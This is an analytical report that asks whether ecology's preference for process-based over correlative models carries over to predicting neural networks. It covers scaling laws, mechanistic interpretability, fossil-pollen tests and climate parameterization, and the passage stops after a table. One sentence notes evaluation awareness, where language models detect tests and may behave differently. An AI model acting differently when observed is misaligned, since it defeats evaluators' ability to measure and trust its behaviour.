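# Where the comparison with climate and ecology breaks down for predicting trained neural networks

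## The lesson from climate and ecology, and how it is carried over to neural networks

Ecologists and climate scientists regularly have to predict how a system will behave in conditions that nobody has observed, such as a forest in a climate warmer than any in its history. They use two broad kinds of model. A correlative model summarizes observed associations, for instance between temperature and where a species lives, without representing their causes. A process-based model (some ecologists write "process-explicit") represents the causes of the outcome, such as a plant's physiology or the flow of energy through the atmosphere. A working rule in both fields, which this report calls "the lesson", is that process-based models deserve more trust than correlative ones once conditions depart from the record.

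Machine-learning researchers have a prediction problem that looks much the same. They want to know what a neural network, the kind of program behind current AI systems, will do when someone builds it larger or gives it inputs unlike any in its tests. Scaling laws, fitted curves relating a network's error to its size, data or training compute, look like correlative models. Mechanistic interpretability, research that tries to identify the internal computations by which a trained network produces its outputs, looks process-based. So the lesson seems to favour mechanistic interpretability for predictions about conditions in which networks haven't been tested. This argument doesn't appear to have a canonical statement. Whether it works depends on what the lesson relies on in climate science and ecology.

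### Conditions off the record

No-analog conditions are conditions, or combinations of them, that are absent from the record used to build a model. *Projected distributions of novel and disappearing climates by 2100 AD* (Williams, Jackson and Kutzbach, 2007) warned that future climates with no current counterpart may bring together species that do not live together today. *The projection of species distribution models and the problem of non-analog climate* (Fitzpatrick and Hargrove, 2009) cites that paper's estimate that a quarter or more of the Earth's land surface may have such a climate by 2100.

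A combination of conditions can be unlike anything in the record even when each variable is within its recorded range. If the record holds only cool wet sites and warm dry ones, for example, it contains nothing like a warm wet site, although that site's temperature and rainfall are each within range. Fitzpatrick and Hargrove point out that one common safeguard, holding each variable within its recorded range, can miss this case.

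They study the species distribution model, which relates the places where a species lives to the conditions there and then projects that relationship onto another region or a future climate. They argue that a species' present distribution alone carries no information about how the species would respond to a novel environment, so the model should be able to output "no prediction" as well as "present" and "absent". Without that option, the map may show a species as absent from places that would suit it, or show excellent habitat only because a fitted curve was extrapolated beyond its data.

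Fitzpatrick and Hargrove find where a forecast should stop by modeling the whole home region as if it were a species and looking for its conditions elsewhere. They used six variables from satellite data to try this on the Caspian Sea, whose animals have invaded the North American Great Lakes. The near-shore waters of several lakes and most of Lake Erie resembled some part of the Caspian, but the interior of Lake Superior did not, so a model built on a Caspian species could not support a forecast there. In a second trial, on a biodiversity hotspot in southwestern Australia, forecasts for 2080 remained possible across most of the region under one climate scenario but became unreliable across most of it under another.

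The Australian case also shows that whether conditions count as "no-analog" depends on the record they are compared with. Some of the apparently novel conditions already existed in the neighboring desert, so a model fitted to a larger home region would have covered them. Using a larger region doesn't help when the conditions are new to the whole planet. Fitzpatrick and Hargrove claim only that forecasting then needs information from somewhere other than the species' distribution.

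### A plant at 33 °C

An invented example shows what that other information does. A plant's growth rate rises with temperature T (in °C) as T/25, reaches 1 at 25 °C, and then falls as (35 − T)/10 to 0 at 35 °C. Field records cover only 5 to 20 °C.

A straight line fitted to those records recovers T/25 exactly. At 24 °C it gives 0.96, which is correct even though 24 °C is outside the recorded range. At 33 °C it gives 33/25 = 1.32, more than six times the plant's real rate of (35 − 33)/10 = 0.2. More data between 5 and 20 °C would not reveal this error.

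The process-based model gives 0.2 only because the plant's response to heat was measured separately, for example in a heated growth chamber. Without that measurement, a botanist could still build a model in which growth peaks and then declines, but would have to estimate the peak from the field records. A peak at 21 °C followed by a decline over the next ten degrees fits every record and gives zero growth at 33 °C. A peak at 33 °C also fits every record, but gives 1.32. The model has the right form in both cases, yet the records barely constrain its forecast.

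This problem comes up constantly in real models. In 2012 a group of ecologists reviewed species distribution models and placed them along a range from purely correlative to "forward process-based". Critics replied that process-based models with fitted parameters belong in a class of their own, because they combine the strengths of both ends. The group answered in *Process, correlation and parameter fitting in species distribution models* (Schymanski, Dormann and colleagues, 2013) that such models can combine the weaknesses too. If the process description and independent knowledge do not constrain the outcome enough, fitting the remaining parameters to the species' distribution may produce a model that extrapolates about as poorly as a purely correlative one, while giving an "illusion of predictive power". In a related example from the paper, an ecologist adds a model of a species' spread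 to a correlative map of suitable habitat, fitted to where the species now lives. The map may already reflect the places the species never managed to reach, so the combined model may count the same limit twice.

Schymanski and colleagues say that no method is intrinsically superior. They accept their critics' point that more than one range may be useful, and suggest separating how far a model represents processes explicitly from how far it relies on distribution data as input. This separation is worth keeping for neural networks. The plant model with an estimated peak represents a process, but its decisive number still comes from the record.

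### What a network is and how training shapes it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It consists of a long chain of simple steps, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple rule, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. In a language model, the input is text split into words and pieces of words, called tokens, and the output is a probability for every possible next token.

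Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list four components of such a system: the architecture (how the steps fit together), the data, a task that defines the error, and a learning rule. Training is the process of changing the weights until the error is low. The usual learning rule is gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that lowers the error:

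new weight = old weight − η × (slope of the error with respect to that weight)

Here η, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the size of the step.

One can work through this by hand for the plant. Suppose a network has a single weight w, predicts growth as w × T, and is trained on one record, growth of 0.4 at 10 °C. If w starts at 0, the squared error is (0 − 0.4)² = 0.16, and its slope with respect to w is 2 × 10 × (0 − 0.4) = −8. With η = 0.001, the first step moves the weight to 0.008, and the error falls to about 0.10. The second step moves the weight to 0.0144, and further steps bring it closer to 0.04, the 1/25 in the true growth rule. A large network has billions of weights, and the same kind of rule adjusts all of them together. The engineers choose the four components but do not write the computation that the finished weights carry out.

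The lesson here is about the models that researchers build to predict a trained network, so the network takes the place of the plant. This is separate from the sense in which any trained network is itself a correlative model of its training data. The one-weight network, for example, has become the straight line that fails at 33 °C.

### Why scaling laws look correlative

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 language models, from 70 million to over 16 billion weights, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. It has the form

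L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where L is the loss (the average error in predicting the next token), N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The term A/N^a stands for the cost of a finite network, and B/D^b for the cost of finite data seen only once. The five constants E, A, B, a and b come from fitting the curve to finished training runs.

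In a replication, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the runs from a published plot and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. For a network of 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula then gives

L ≈ 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075 ≈ 1.97

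which means that the network is, on average, about as uncertain as someone choosing among seven equally likely tokens. Doubling the number of weights would lower L by less than 0.02.

The original constants, before rounding, give about 1.92 for the same network, so the two fits nearly agree on the loss. Yet the original constants imply that a developer should train on roughly 70 tokens per weight, while those of Besiroglu and colleagues imply about 20. Hoffmann and colleagues also found support for 20 with their other two methods, and used that ratio for Chinchilla, their 70-billion-weight model. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later found the advice robust to perturbations of the method. Correlative models can be very useful, and developers still base their use of scaling laws in the main phase of training on Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, according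 to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026).

The formula looks correlative because its constants come from past runs and none of its terms refers to anything the network computes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, says that a fitted power law "summarizes a regime; it does not identify the mechanism by itself". It adds that scaling can break when, for example, the data change or the model's behaviour changes in kind. Simon and colleagues class scaling laws as "simple empirical laws" alongside those of Kepler, who described the orbits of the planets before anyone could derive them.

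The formula is not at the very end of the range, though. Hoffmann and colleagues derived its three terms by decomposing the expected loss, and they cited theory that gives exponents of 1/2 in simpler settings. But the fitted exponents were 0.34 and 0.28, which theory does not yet explain. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) is more dismissive, arguing that the two-variable formula lacks "a strong theoretical basis" and that a small neural network could fit the curve instead.

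Predictions for neural networks face a problem much like the plant's unmeasured peak. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs, fitted the formula by the standard procedure and then searched for other constants that matched the runs at least as well. They extended the resulting curves to 300 times the largest training compute in each set. The curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. Part of that spread comes from poor fitting, since the standard fits missed the best achievable match by between 2 and 180 percent. But nearly perfect fits can also Differ widely. On synthetic data, they found two curves within 1 percent of the best match that still differed 75-fold. The problem is much smaller for a run planned at twice the recorded compute than for one at 300 times.

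### Why mechanistic interpretability looks process-based

Mechanistic interpretability starts with a network's internal workings. Suppose a language model reliably writes "the keys are" and "the key is". A researcher might propose that one group of weights detects whether the subject is plural and that another uses this to raise the probability of the matching verb. The researcher can test the proposal by altering the signal between the two groups while the model runs. If the model now writes "the keys is", the proposal has passed a test that could not be done with only a record of the model's past sentences.

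As in the growth chamber, the researcher intervenes on a part, learns what it does and uses the parts to predict how the whole will behave, including on sentences that nobody has tried. Simon and colleagues describe the field's ambition as "the biology of deep learning" and their own programme, a mathematical theory of training, as its physics. The plant example showed the limit of this resemblance. The botanist's model got its 0.2 because the chamber reached 33 °C. If the researcher has only altered the plural signal in short, ordinary sentences, the account of the mechanism represents a process, but the evidence for it still comes from inside the record.

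### The five conditions

The lesson holds only for systems that meet five conditions, although it looks like a general truth about models. The example of the plant depends on all five.

1. A process description still holds in the new regime. The decline above 25 °C must work in a hot field in the year 2080 as it worked in the chamber.
2. Researchers can study the parts separately. Someone had to expose the plant to heat apart from everything else that changes in a hot summer.
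3. The parts do not reorganize. If the population evolves a higher heat limit, the measured 35 °C describes a plant that no longer exists.
4. Measurement does not change behaviour. A thermometer beside the plant leaves its growth alone.
5. Past departures exist on which to test the model. One freak summer at 30 °C would have exposed the straight line, which gives 1.2 where the plant manages 0.5.

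Climate science and ecology meet these conditions to different degrees, so a network can resemble one without resembling the other. Energy and mass are conserved in a warmer atmosphere as in a cooler one, physicists can measure in a laboratory how carbon dioxide absorbs heat, and air does not adapt. Ecology has no comparable law that fixes where a species will live. Physiologists can measure an animal's heat tolerance in isolation, but its relationships with competitors and predators are harder to study in a laboratory, and Williams and colleagues expect those relationships to change when novel climates produce new communities. Populations also evolve, so ecology may not meet the third condition, even though it is one of the sources of the lesson.

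Climate prediction has disadvantages too. Climate models contain parameters that nobody can measure directly, so scientists adjust, or "tune", them until the output matches observations. To warn ecologists about fitting, Schymanski and colleagues quoted the atmospheric scientists Randall and Wielicki, who complained in 1997 that tuning artificially prevents a model from producing a bad result, even though a bad result is the most useful outcome of comparing a model with measurements. Climate scientists also have only one Earth to study, and its large departures from the present climate lie mostly in the distant past. Ecologists have many species, and each invasion of a new continent is a kind of departure from past conditions, but they have not always used these cases to test their models. Schymanski and colleagues found no systematic validation in any of the 20 papers they examined that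 applied CLIMEX, a widely used species model.

Neural networks seem to meet the second condition better than the climate or ecosystems do, because a researcher can record and alter every weight and intermediate value. They may meet the fourth condition less well than plants do, because some language models can tell that an input comes from a test, an ability known as evaluation awareness.

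## What tests in ecology show about the two kinds of model

Ecologists recommended process-based models for new climates long before they had much evidence that these models did better there. Van der Meersch, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) write in *Paleorecords Reveal Biological Mechanisms Crucial for Reliable Species Range Shift Projections* that their field takes this advantage for granted, although nobody had really demonstrated it. Testing it requires a record of where species lived under unfamiliar conditions. Fossil pollen provides such a record, as do plants that people have carried to other continents.

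### Five trees over 12,000 years

Van der Meersch and colleagues tested nine models of where tree species can live on five European forest trees (beech, silver fir, holm oak and two deciduous oaks). They used simulated past climates to run the models for a series of periods beginning 12,000 years ago, then compared the results with fossil pollen.

Five of the models were correlative, including MaxEnt, the most widely used species distribution model. The researchers fitted them to the trees' present ranges, using four climate variables, such as the minimum temperature of the coldest month, and two soil properties. The other four were two versions each of the process-based models PHENOFIT and CASTANEA. PHENOFIT, with about 30 parameters, calculates when a tree's leaves unfold, its flowers open and its fruit ripens. It then estimates the damage from frost and drought at each stage, and whether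 an average adult tree would survive and reproduce. CASTANEA, with about 80 parameters, tracks carbon and water through a tree by simulating photosynthesis, respiration, water loss and growth.

A tree may be missing from a suitable place because its seeds have not arrived yet. Van der Meersch and colleagues therefore combined every model with the same simulation of seed dispersal, which started from the places that the model judged suitable about 12,000 years ago. They scored the resulting ranges with the Sørensen index:

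score = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

If a model predicts the tree at 60 sites, pollen shows it at 50, and 40 sites are in both groups, the score is 80/(80 + 20 + 10), or about 0.73. The researchers used the same index to compare climates. A climatic dissimilarity of 0 means a past climate covers the same combinations of temperature and rainfall as the twentieth century, and 1 means the two have none in common.

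Every kind of model did worse as the climate became less familiar, but the correlative models declined fastest. The table gives the slope of each decline, and its last column converts the slopes into scores, assuming they are on the log-odds scale that regressions of this type normally use.

| Kind of model | Slope of score against dissimilarity | 95% interval | What a score of 0.60 becomes if dissimilarity rises by 0.1 |
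|---|---|---|---|
| Correlative | −11.0 | −13.2 to −8.9 | about 0.33 |
| Process-based, fitted to the trees' ranges | −6.1 | −8.6 to −3.6 | about 0.45 |
| Process-based, with separately obtained parameters | −4.4 | −7.1 to −1.8 | about 0.49 |

For the period before 8,200 years ago, the correlative models scored clearly lower than both kinds of process-based model. For more recent and more familiar climates, the scores did not differ significantly, even though the correlative models fit the trees' present ranges more closely.

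The process-based models' advantage depends heavily on the first few centuries of the simulation. The dissimilarity was roughly 0.45 to 0.55 around 12,000 years ago but had fallen below 0.3 by 11,500 years ago. When the trees began spreading 11,500 years ago or later in the simulation, the two kinds of model did about equally well. The process-based models seem to have gained their lead from better starting maps. Some models predicted no suitable place for holm oak in southern Spain, for example, so their simulations missed a migration route and left large areas empty thousands of years later. This evidence is indirect, because the researchers could not check the starting maps against fossils. Successive periods also depend on the same starting map, so the study probably contains fewer independent trials than its very small p-values suggest.

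The result also varied by tree. For deciduous oaks, the correlative models got worse much faster than the others, but for beech, all the models got worse at a similar rate. None of them predicted holm oak well, even for recent millennia.

The preprint, *Biological mechanisms are necessary to improve projections of species range shifts* (2024), made a stronger claim than the published paper. Its abstract says that the performance of correlative models "decreases twice as fast" as that of process-based models, and its discussion says that process-based models did consistently better throughout the 12,000 years. The published abstract says only that process-based models "tend to outperform" correlative models in the most dissimilar conditions. The slopes are the same in both versions, and "twice as fast" is a fair rounding, since the correlative slope is 1.8 times one process-based slope and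 2.5 times the other. But the published wording fits the evidence better than "consistently" does, because the preprint found no significant difference over the last 8,200 years.

### Equations or measured numbers

A process-based model usually differs from a correlative one in two ways. Its equations represent causes, and many of its parameters come from measurements of something other than the species' range. Either difference could make it more robust, but some definitions don't separate the two. *Can mechanism inform species' distribution models?* (Buckley, Urban and colleagues, 2010) counts a model as mechanistic only if its parameters come from sources independent of the current distribution.

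Van der Meersch and colleagues separated the two differences by making two versions each of PHENOFIT and CASTANEA. For the "expert" version, they measured parameters directly, took them from the literature or calibrated them on observations of the process concerned. For the "fitted" version, they used a search algorithm to find the parameter values that best reproduced the tree's present range. The fitted version therefore has the equations of a process-based model, but its parameters are estimated in the same way as those of a correlative model.

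The fitted versions still deteriorated more slowly than the correlative models. They matched the expert versions in the oldest climates and slightly outperformed them in the more recent ones. So in this test the robustness came mainly from the models' structure, and obtaining the parameters separately added little detectable benefit.

The fitted versions thus avoided the failure that Schymanski and colleagues warned of and that the invented plant with its unmeasured peak illustrated. PHENOFIT's equations apparently constrained these trees more tightly. But Van der Meersch and colleagues warn that fitting to a species' range doesn't guarantee correct parameter values.

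The equations came from decades of experiments and observations, some of them under extreme conditions in the laboratory. A fitted version discards the measured numbers but keeps what ecologists learned from those experiments about the form of the tree's responses, so its success doesn't show that anyone could have found the right equations by looking at maps of where trees grow. The process-based models also received daily weather, while the correlative models received only the summaries, so some of the advantage attributed to structure may come from this richer input.

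Measured numbers can also make a model worse. Buckley and colleagues calculated from physiological measurements that a female North American fence lizard needs 1,315 hours of foraging a year to produce her eggs. One of their models treated every place that offered less time as uninhabitable. The model's other parts were reasonable, but because of this threshold it correctly identified only 4 percent of the map cells where the lizard lives. The researchers suspect that part of the problem was their temperature data, which came from two meters above the ground and probably made the lizards' surroundings look too cold.

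### Australian plants on other continents

Higgins, Larcombe and colleagues (2020), in *Predictive ability of a process‐based versus a correlative species distribution model*, gave both kinds of model the same environmental data. They fitted the models to the Australian records of 664 acacia and eucalypt species and then predicted where those species would grow outside Australia. Forty-six of the species had enough records abroad to test the predictions.

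MaxEnt was the correlative model. The process-based model, TTR-SDM, simulates how much carbon and nitrogen a plant takes up each month, given the temperature, light, soil moisture and soil nitrogen. Whichever factor is scarcest limits uptake. The model then converts the plant's final biomass into a probability that the species is present. Its equations prescribe the shape of each response, so carbon uptake, for instance, must rise with temperature, level off and then fall. The parameter values come from fitting the model to the species' distribution, so this is another test of structure without separately measured parameters. A second version replaced part of the fitted model with a standard model of photosynthesis that used the same fixed values for every species, which reduced the number of fitted parameters from 29 to 21.

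The table uses three measures. Sensitivity is the share of recorded occurrences that a model predicts. AUC is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen presence above a randomly chosen absence, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Bias is the share of test points that the model marks as suitable, minus the share where the species is recorded.

| | MaxEnt | Growth model, standard version | Growth model, fixed photosynthesis |
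|---|---|---|---|
| Mean AUC in Australia | 0.986 | 0.965 | 0.964 |
| Mean AUC abroad | 0.612 | 0.720 | 0.754 |
| Sensitivity abroad, compared with MaxEnt | – | 0.25 higher | 0.35 higher |
| Bias abroad, compared with MaxEnt | – | 0.14 higher | 0.20 higher |
| Records of *Acacia saligna* abroad correctly predicted, out of 322 | 69 | 219 | 262 |

MaxEnt described the Australian data better than the growth model did, but predicted the foreign data less well. For example, MaxEnt predicted the presence of *Acacia saligna*, an Australian wattle, in the Western Cape of South Africa but missed it in Ethiopia, Mexico, California and the Iberian Peninsula. The growth model classed all of these regions as suitable.

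The growth model predicted larger ranges than MaxEnt, which can by itself raise sensitivity without making the predictions more useful. For example, a map that marks the whole world as suitable has perfect sensitivity but is useless. Here the extra area mostly corrected an error, because MaxEnt had marked too little area as suitable for all 46 species, and the two versions of the growth model still marked too little for 43 and 39 of them.

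The bias figures also allow a rough estimate of the loss in specificity, the share of absences that a model predicts correctly. If the averages in the table described a single species with 100 test points, 50 of them presences, the standard growth model would mark 14 more points as suitable than MaxEnt. A sensitivity gain of 0.25 means that 12 or 13 of those points would be correct, leaving one or two extra false alarms among the 50 absences, so specificity would fall by about 0.03. If only 10 of the 100 points were presences, two or three of the extra points would be correct and specificity would fall by about 0.13.

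Ecologists often combine sensitivity and specificity in the true skill statistic, which is their sum minus 1. By this estimate, the statistic rises by about 0.22 in the first case and 0.12 in the second, so a larger predicted range does not explain all of the growth model's advantage. Higgins and colleagues report that the statistic closely followed AUC, which also favored the growth model. Some of the apparent false alarms may be places the plants have yet to reach, since many of these species are still spreading abroad.

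Dissimilarity affected the models much as it did for European trees. Where conditions abroad were similar to those in Australia, all the models had about the same chance of predicting a recorded occurrence. As conditions became less similar, that chance fell fastest for MaxEnt and slowest for the version with fixed photosynthesis. That version also did slightly better than the standard one abroad and no worse in Australia. Independent knowledge of parameters seems to have helped a little, but the standard version already had most of the improvement over MaxEnt.

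Higgins and colleagues are cautious about their result. They call the accuracy of all the models "rather poor" abroad. They chose environmental variables that suited the growth model, ran MaxEnt on its default settings and gave it fewer background points than usual. They think better settings might have improved its performance. Higgins had helped to develop the growth model, and MaxEnt was the only correlative model in the test. In an earlier comparison they cite, MaxEnt was among the best models at making predictions in new regions.

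### Comparisons without a clear winner

Three other comparisons found no clear advantage for mechanistic models. Buckley and colleagues, whose lizard threshold failed badly, compared three mechanistic models with correlative ones on the fence lizard and on a butterfly, the sachem skipper. For the lizard, the correlative model MaxEnt classified 85 percent of map cells correctly, and the mechanistic models classified between 57 and 76 percent correctly. For the butterfly, the correlative models classified 73 to 80 percent correctly and the mechanistic models 63 to 77 percent.

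All of these scores are for present ranges, where the lesson does not imply that process-based models have any advantage. The forecasts for 3 °C of warming are more relevant, and they diverged widely. MaxEnt projected that the lizard's range would grow by 10 percent, while two of the mechanistic models projected growth of 40 and 55 percent. Buckley and colleagues could not tell which forecast was better, because they lacked the historical records for a hindcast.

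Shabani, Kumar and Ahmadi (2016), in *A comparison of absolute performance*, tested their models in a new region. They fitted the models to worldwide records of eight species, including wheat, cotton and several invasive plants, but left out the Australian records and used the models to predict them. Their process-based model, CLIMEX, combines physiological parameters with adjustments to match known occurrences. It correctly predicted about as many of the Australian occurrences as the better correlative models did, without marking much more of the continent as suitable. Shabani and colleagues could not calculate specificity or the skill statistic for CLIMEX, so the comparison does not establish whether it was the better model overall.

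Their results show how much correlative models differ. Random forest, a flexible machine-learning method, had a perfect AUC on the training data for all eight species but an average skill of only 0.12 in Australia. A much simpler regression scored 0.49. A process-based model could therefore look good only because it was compared with a poorly chosen correlative model. Van der Meersch and colleagues guarded against this by repeating their analysis with only the strongest correlative models, which did not change their results.

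*Comparison of four modeling tools for the prediction of potential distribution* (Magarey, Newton and colleagues, 2018) used the strictest procedure. Modelers received the locations of six weeds outside the United States, without the species' names, and predicted where the weeds would grow inside it. The tools included MaxEnt, two simple climate-matching methods and a process-based model from the same family as the one Higgins and colleagues used. Higgins also co-authored this study. The choice of tool made little difference. The identity of the weed accounted for 69.1 percent of the variance in the area predicted to be suitable and 48.5 percent of the variance in sensitivity. Magarey and colleagues conclude that simple tools might do as well as complex ones for this task.

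These results may be compatible with the two positive ones. Shabani and colleagues and Magarey and colleagues fitted their models to records from almost the whole world, and a weed that already grows on several continents has probably met most of the conditions it would find on another. Higgins and colleagues, by contrast, had records from one continent and made predictions for all the others. The tests on European trees also showed no difference between the kinds of model until the climate became quite unfamiliar. If this reading is right, process-based models are worth the extra effort only when conditions differ considerably from those in the records. This is still a conjecture. Shabani and colleagues point out that parts of Australia may have climates found nowhere else, and tests on six or eight species could easily miss a real difference.

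### Support without a law for species ranges

The ecological evidence bears on one objection to applying the lesson to neural networks, which is that a process-based account of a network may lack what makes process-based models trustworthy. Climate models rely on the conservation of energy and mass, and no comparable law determines what a trained network will do.

But no conservation law determines where beech trees grow either. CASTANEA tracks the carbon and water that pass through a tree, and although both are conserved, this doesn't determine the tree's range. To turn CASTANEA's estimate of growth into a map, Van der Meersch and colleagues had to choose a growth threshold above which they counted the species as able to live in a place, and they chose the one that best matched its present range. PHENOFIT relies mainly on the timing of a tree's development and the damage it suffers, neither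 of which is a conserved quantity. As a group, these models still held up better than correlative ones in the least familiar climates.

The lack of a conservation law is therefore not enough to reject the lesson for networks. Anyone who objects has to identify something else that the trees had and networks lack. One candidate is stability, since the physiology modelled in PHENOFIT and CASTANEA stayed similar enough over 12,000 years for the models to be useful, despite any evolution. Another is prior knowledge, since decades of experimental work on the parts had established the form of the equations before anyone fitted them to a map. The fitted versions suggest that researchers might predict a network's behaviour even if they have to estimate some parameters from its past outputs, provided that they have the form of the mechanism right.

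## What conservation laws fix in a climate model and what has to be fitted

Unlike the tree models, climate models contain laws about the quantity people most want to forecast, the planet's temperature. This makes them a good case for studying what such laws add and how much scientists still have to fit.

### Boxes and budgets

A climate model divides the atmosphere and the ocean into boxes, typically about 100 km wide according to Huntingford, Nicoll and colleagues, in *Potential for Equation Discovery with AI in the Climate Sciences*. For each box, the computer tracks mass, momentum and energy, and repeatedly works out how they change over a short interval, such as half an hour. The rule has the same form each time:

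change in the box = inflow − outflow + sources inside the box

Air is neither created nor destroyed. Forces such as pressure and friction change its momentum, and its energy changes when it absorbs or emits radiation or when water vapor condenses and releases heat. Whatever leaves one grid box enters its neighbor, so these flows cancel when summed over all the boxes. The planet gains or loses energy only at the top of the atmosphere, where sunlight comes in and reflected light and heat radiation go out.

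The model's radiation scheme computes how sunlight travels down and heat radiation travels up through the layers of air, based on laboratory measurements of how strongly each gas absorbs each wavelength. Scientists can use it to calculate how much less heat escapes to space when carbon dioxide (CO2) doubles, without any record of past warming.

*Towards neural Earth system modelling by integrating artificial intelligence* (Irrgang, Boers and colleagues, 2021) sorts the parts of the Earth system by how well scientists know their laws and parameters. For some of the atmosphere, they know both. For ice sheets and ocean convection, they know the laws but have only a poor idea of the parameters, and for ecosystems and the carbon cycle, they know neither well.

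### Clouds, and how scientists tune them

A climate model with grid boxes 100 km wide cannot represent individual clouds, which may be only a few hundred meters across, or the narrow columns of warm air that rise in convection. Modelers therefore use a parameterization, a simplified formula that estimates the combined effect of these processes from the average conditions in each box.

An invented parameterization shows what conservation leaves open. Suppose clouds form once the relative humidity in a box passes a threshold, and then cover this share of it:

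cloud cover = (humidity − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

With a humidity threshold of 0.80, a box at a humidity of 0.90 is half cloudy. If cloud reflects 50 percent of sunlight and clear sky 10 percent, the box reflects 30 percent. Sunlight at the top of the atmosphere averages about 340 watts per square meter (W/m²), so 102 W/m² goes back to space. Raising the threshold to 0.85 cuts the cloud cover to a third of the box and the reflected sunlight to 79 W/m². The difference of 23 W/m² is nearly six times the direct effect of doubling CO2. Energy is conserved in both versions, because the air and the ground absorb the sunlight that is not reflected.

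Someone therefore has to choose the threshold. According to Irrgang and colleagues, most climate models are too large to calibrate systematically, so modelers often tune such parameters by hand, and they have at most about 170 years of rather sparse observations to check the result against. A common target is the balance between incoming and outgoing energy at the top of the atmosphere, because a model that misses it will warm or cool even when CO2 stays constant.

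Meeting that target doesn't settle how the clouds will respond to warming. In the invented example, a modeler could keep the higher threshold and make up for the missing cloud by making the rest more reflective:

| | Threshold 0.80, cloud reflects 50% | Threshold 0.85, cloud reflects 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud cover at humidity 0.90 | 50% | 33% |
| Sunlight reflected at humidity 0.90 | 102 W/m² | 102 W/m² |
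| Cloud cover at humidity 0.89 | 45% | 27% |
| Sunlight reflected at humidity 0.89 | 95 W/m² | 88 W/m² |

The two versions match the present equally well, but if warming lowers the humidity by one point, the planet absorbs about 7 W/m² more sunlight in one version and 14 in the other. This is the same problem as in the example of the plant with the unmeasured peak. A satellite measurement of cloud cover would tell these two versions apart, but a real model has many more parameters that can compensate for each other.

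Some newer methods search for all the acceptable parameter values. *Machine Learning for Climate Physics and Simulations* (Lai, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2024) describes ensemble Kalman inversion, which looks for a distribution of parameter values that make the model's long-run averages match observations or a finer simulation. Running a full climate model for every candidate would take too long, so some researchers train a fast statistical approximation of the model and use it to sample candidates. These methods show how much uncertainty remains, but they can't reduce it below what the observations allow.

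### From an energy budget to a temperature

The energy budget of the whole planet fits on one line:

N = F − λΔT

N is the rate at which the planet gains energy. F, the forcing, is the energy that a change such as added CO2 initially traps, and ΔT is the warming so far. λ stands for the extra energy that the planet sheds to space for each degree of warming. Warming continues until N is back to zero, and by then

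ΔT = F/λ

For doubled CO2, F is about 3.9 W/m². A warmer planet radiates more heat, and if nothing else changed, this would make λ about 3.2 W/m² per degree. The planet would then warm by 3.9/3.2, or about 1.2 °C.

Warming also causes other changes, called feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapor, which is itself a greenhouse gas. Snow and ice melt and expose darker ground, and clouds may thin or spread. Most of these feedbacks trap more energy and so lower λ. The warming is 2.5 °C if they lower λ to 1.56 and 4 °C if they lower it to 0.98. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gave 2.5 to 4 °C as the likely range in its 2021 report.

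Climate models disagree by more than that. Irrgang and colleagues report that the range across models widened from 2.1–4.7 °C to 1.8–5.6 °C between the last two generations. With F at 3.9, the newer range corresponds to λ between about 2.2 and 0.7. Dividing by λ also magnifies small disagreements. Lowering λ by 0.58 adds less than 0.3 °C if λ starts at 3.2, but 1.5 °C if it starts at 1.56.

The equation comes from conservation of energy, and F and the 3.2 come from the physics of radiation. The feedbacks determine whether the warming is nearer 2 °C or 5 °C, and much of the uncertainty about them comes from clouds, which modelers have to parameterize. But for any positive λ, more CO2 still means a warmer planet, and no setting of the cloud formula can make the planet warm up without a source of energy.

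### Replacing the cloud formulas with a network

If a fitted formula is good enough for clouds, a neural network might represent them better. Using one also tests the lesson directly, because researchers can replace one part of a climate model with a correlative one, leave the rest unchanged and raise the temperature.

In *Deep learning to represent sub-grid processes in climate models*, Rasp, Pritchard and Gentine (2018) used a neural network to calculate the heating and moistening by clouds and radiation on a simulated planet covered entirely by water. The air's motion was still calculated with the usual equations. The training data came from a climate model with a small, finer model inside every grid box, which simulates tall storm clouds directly. They trained the network, which had about half a million weights, on one year of that model's output, around 140 million samples.

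At the temperatures used in training, the model ran stably for years, reproduced the average climate and heaviest rainfall of the reference, and computed these processes about 20 times faster. The network also approximately conserved energy, although its training did not enforce this.

The network failed when Rasp and colleagues warmed the sea surface by 4 °C. The band of strong heating near the equator blurred, and unrealistic patterns appeared in the lower atmosphere. A network trained only on the warmer planet worked well at the equator of the cooler planet but failed at its poles, where temperatures were below anything in its training data. A third network, trained on half a year of each climate, did well in both and at the temperatures in between. So the networks could interpolate between the climates they were trained on but could not extrapolate far beyond them.

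Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021), in *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, cite earlier work in which enforcing the conservation laws exactly still left large errors in a warmer climate. They instead changed the network's inputs, for example by expressing humidity as a percentage of the most water vapor the air can hold. That limit is roughly 15 grams per kilogram at 20 °C and 24 at 28 °C, so 80 percent humidity means about 12 grams in the cooler climate and 19 in the warmer one. A network trained on the cooler climate has many examples at 80 percent but none near 19 grams.

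Beucler and colleagues therefore replaced the amount of water vapor with relative humidity. They also replaced temperature with the buoyancy of a rising parcel of air and rescaled the heat carried by evaporation in a similar way. The table gives mean squared errors for models trained on a water-covered planet 4 °C cooler than the reference and tested on one 4 °C warmer.

| Model | Error in the training climate | Error in a climate 8 °C warmer |
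|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, original inputs | 287 | 759 |
| Linear regression, rescaled inputs | 294 | 671 |
| Network, original inputs | 172 | 2,167 |
| Network, rescaled inputs | 168 | 422 |

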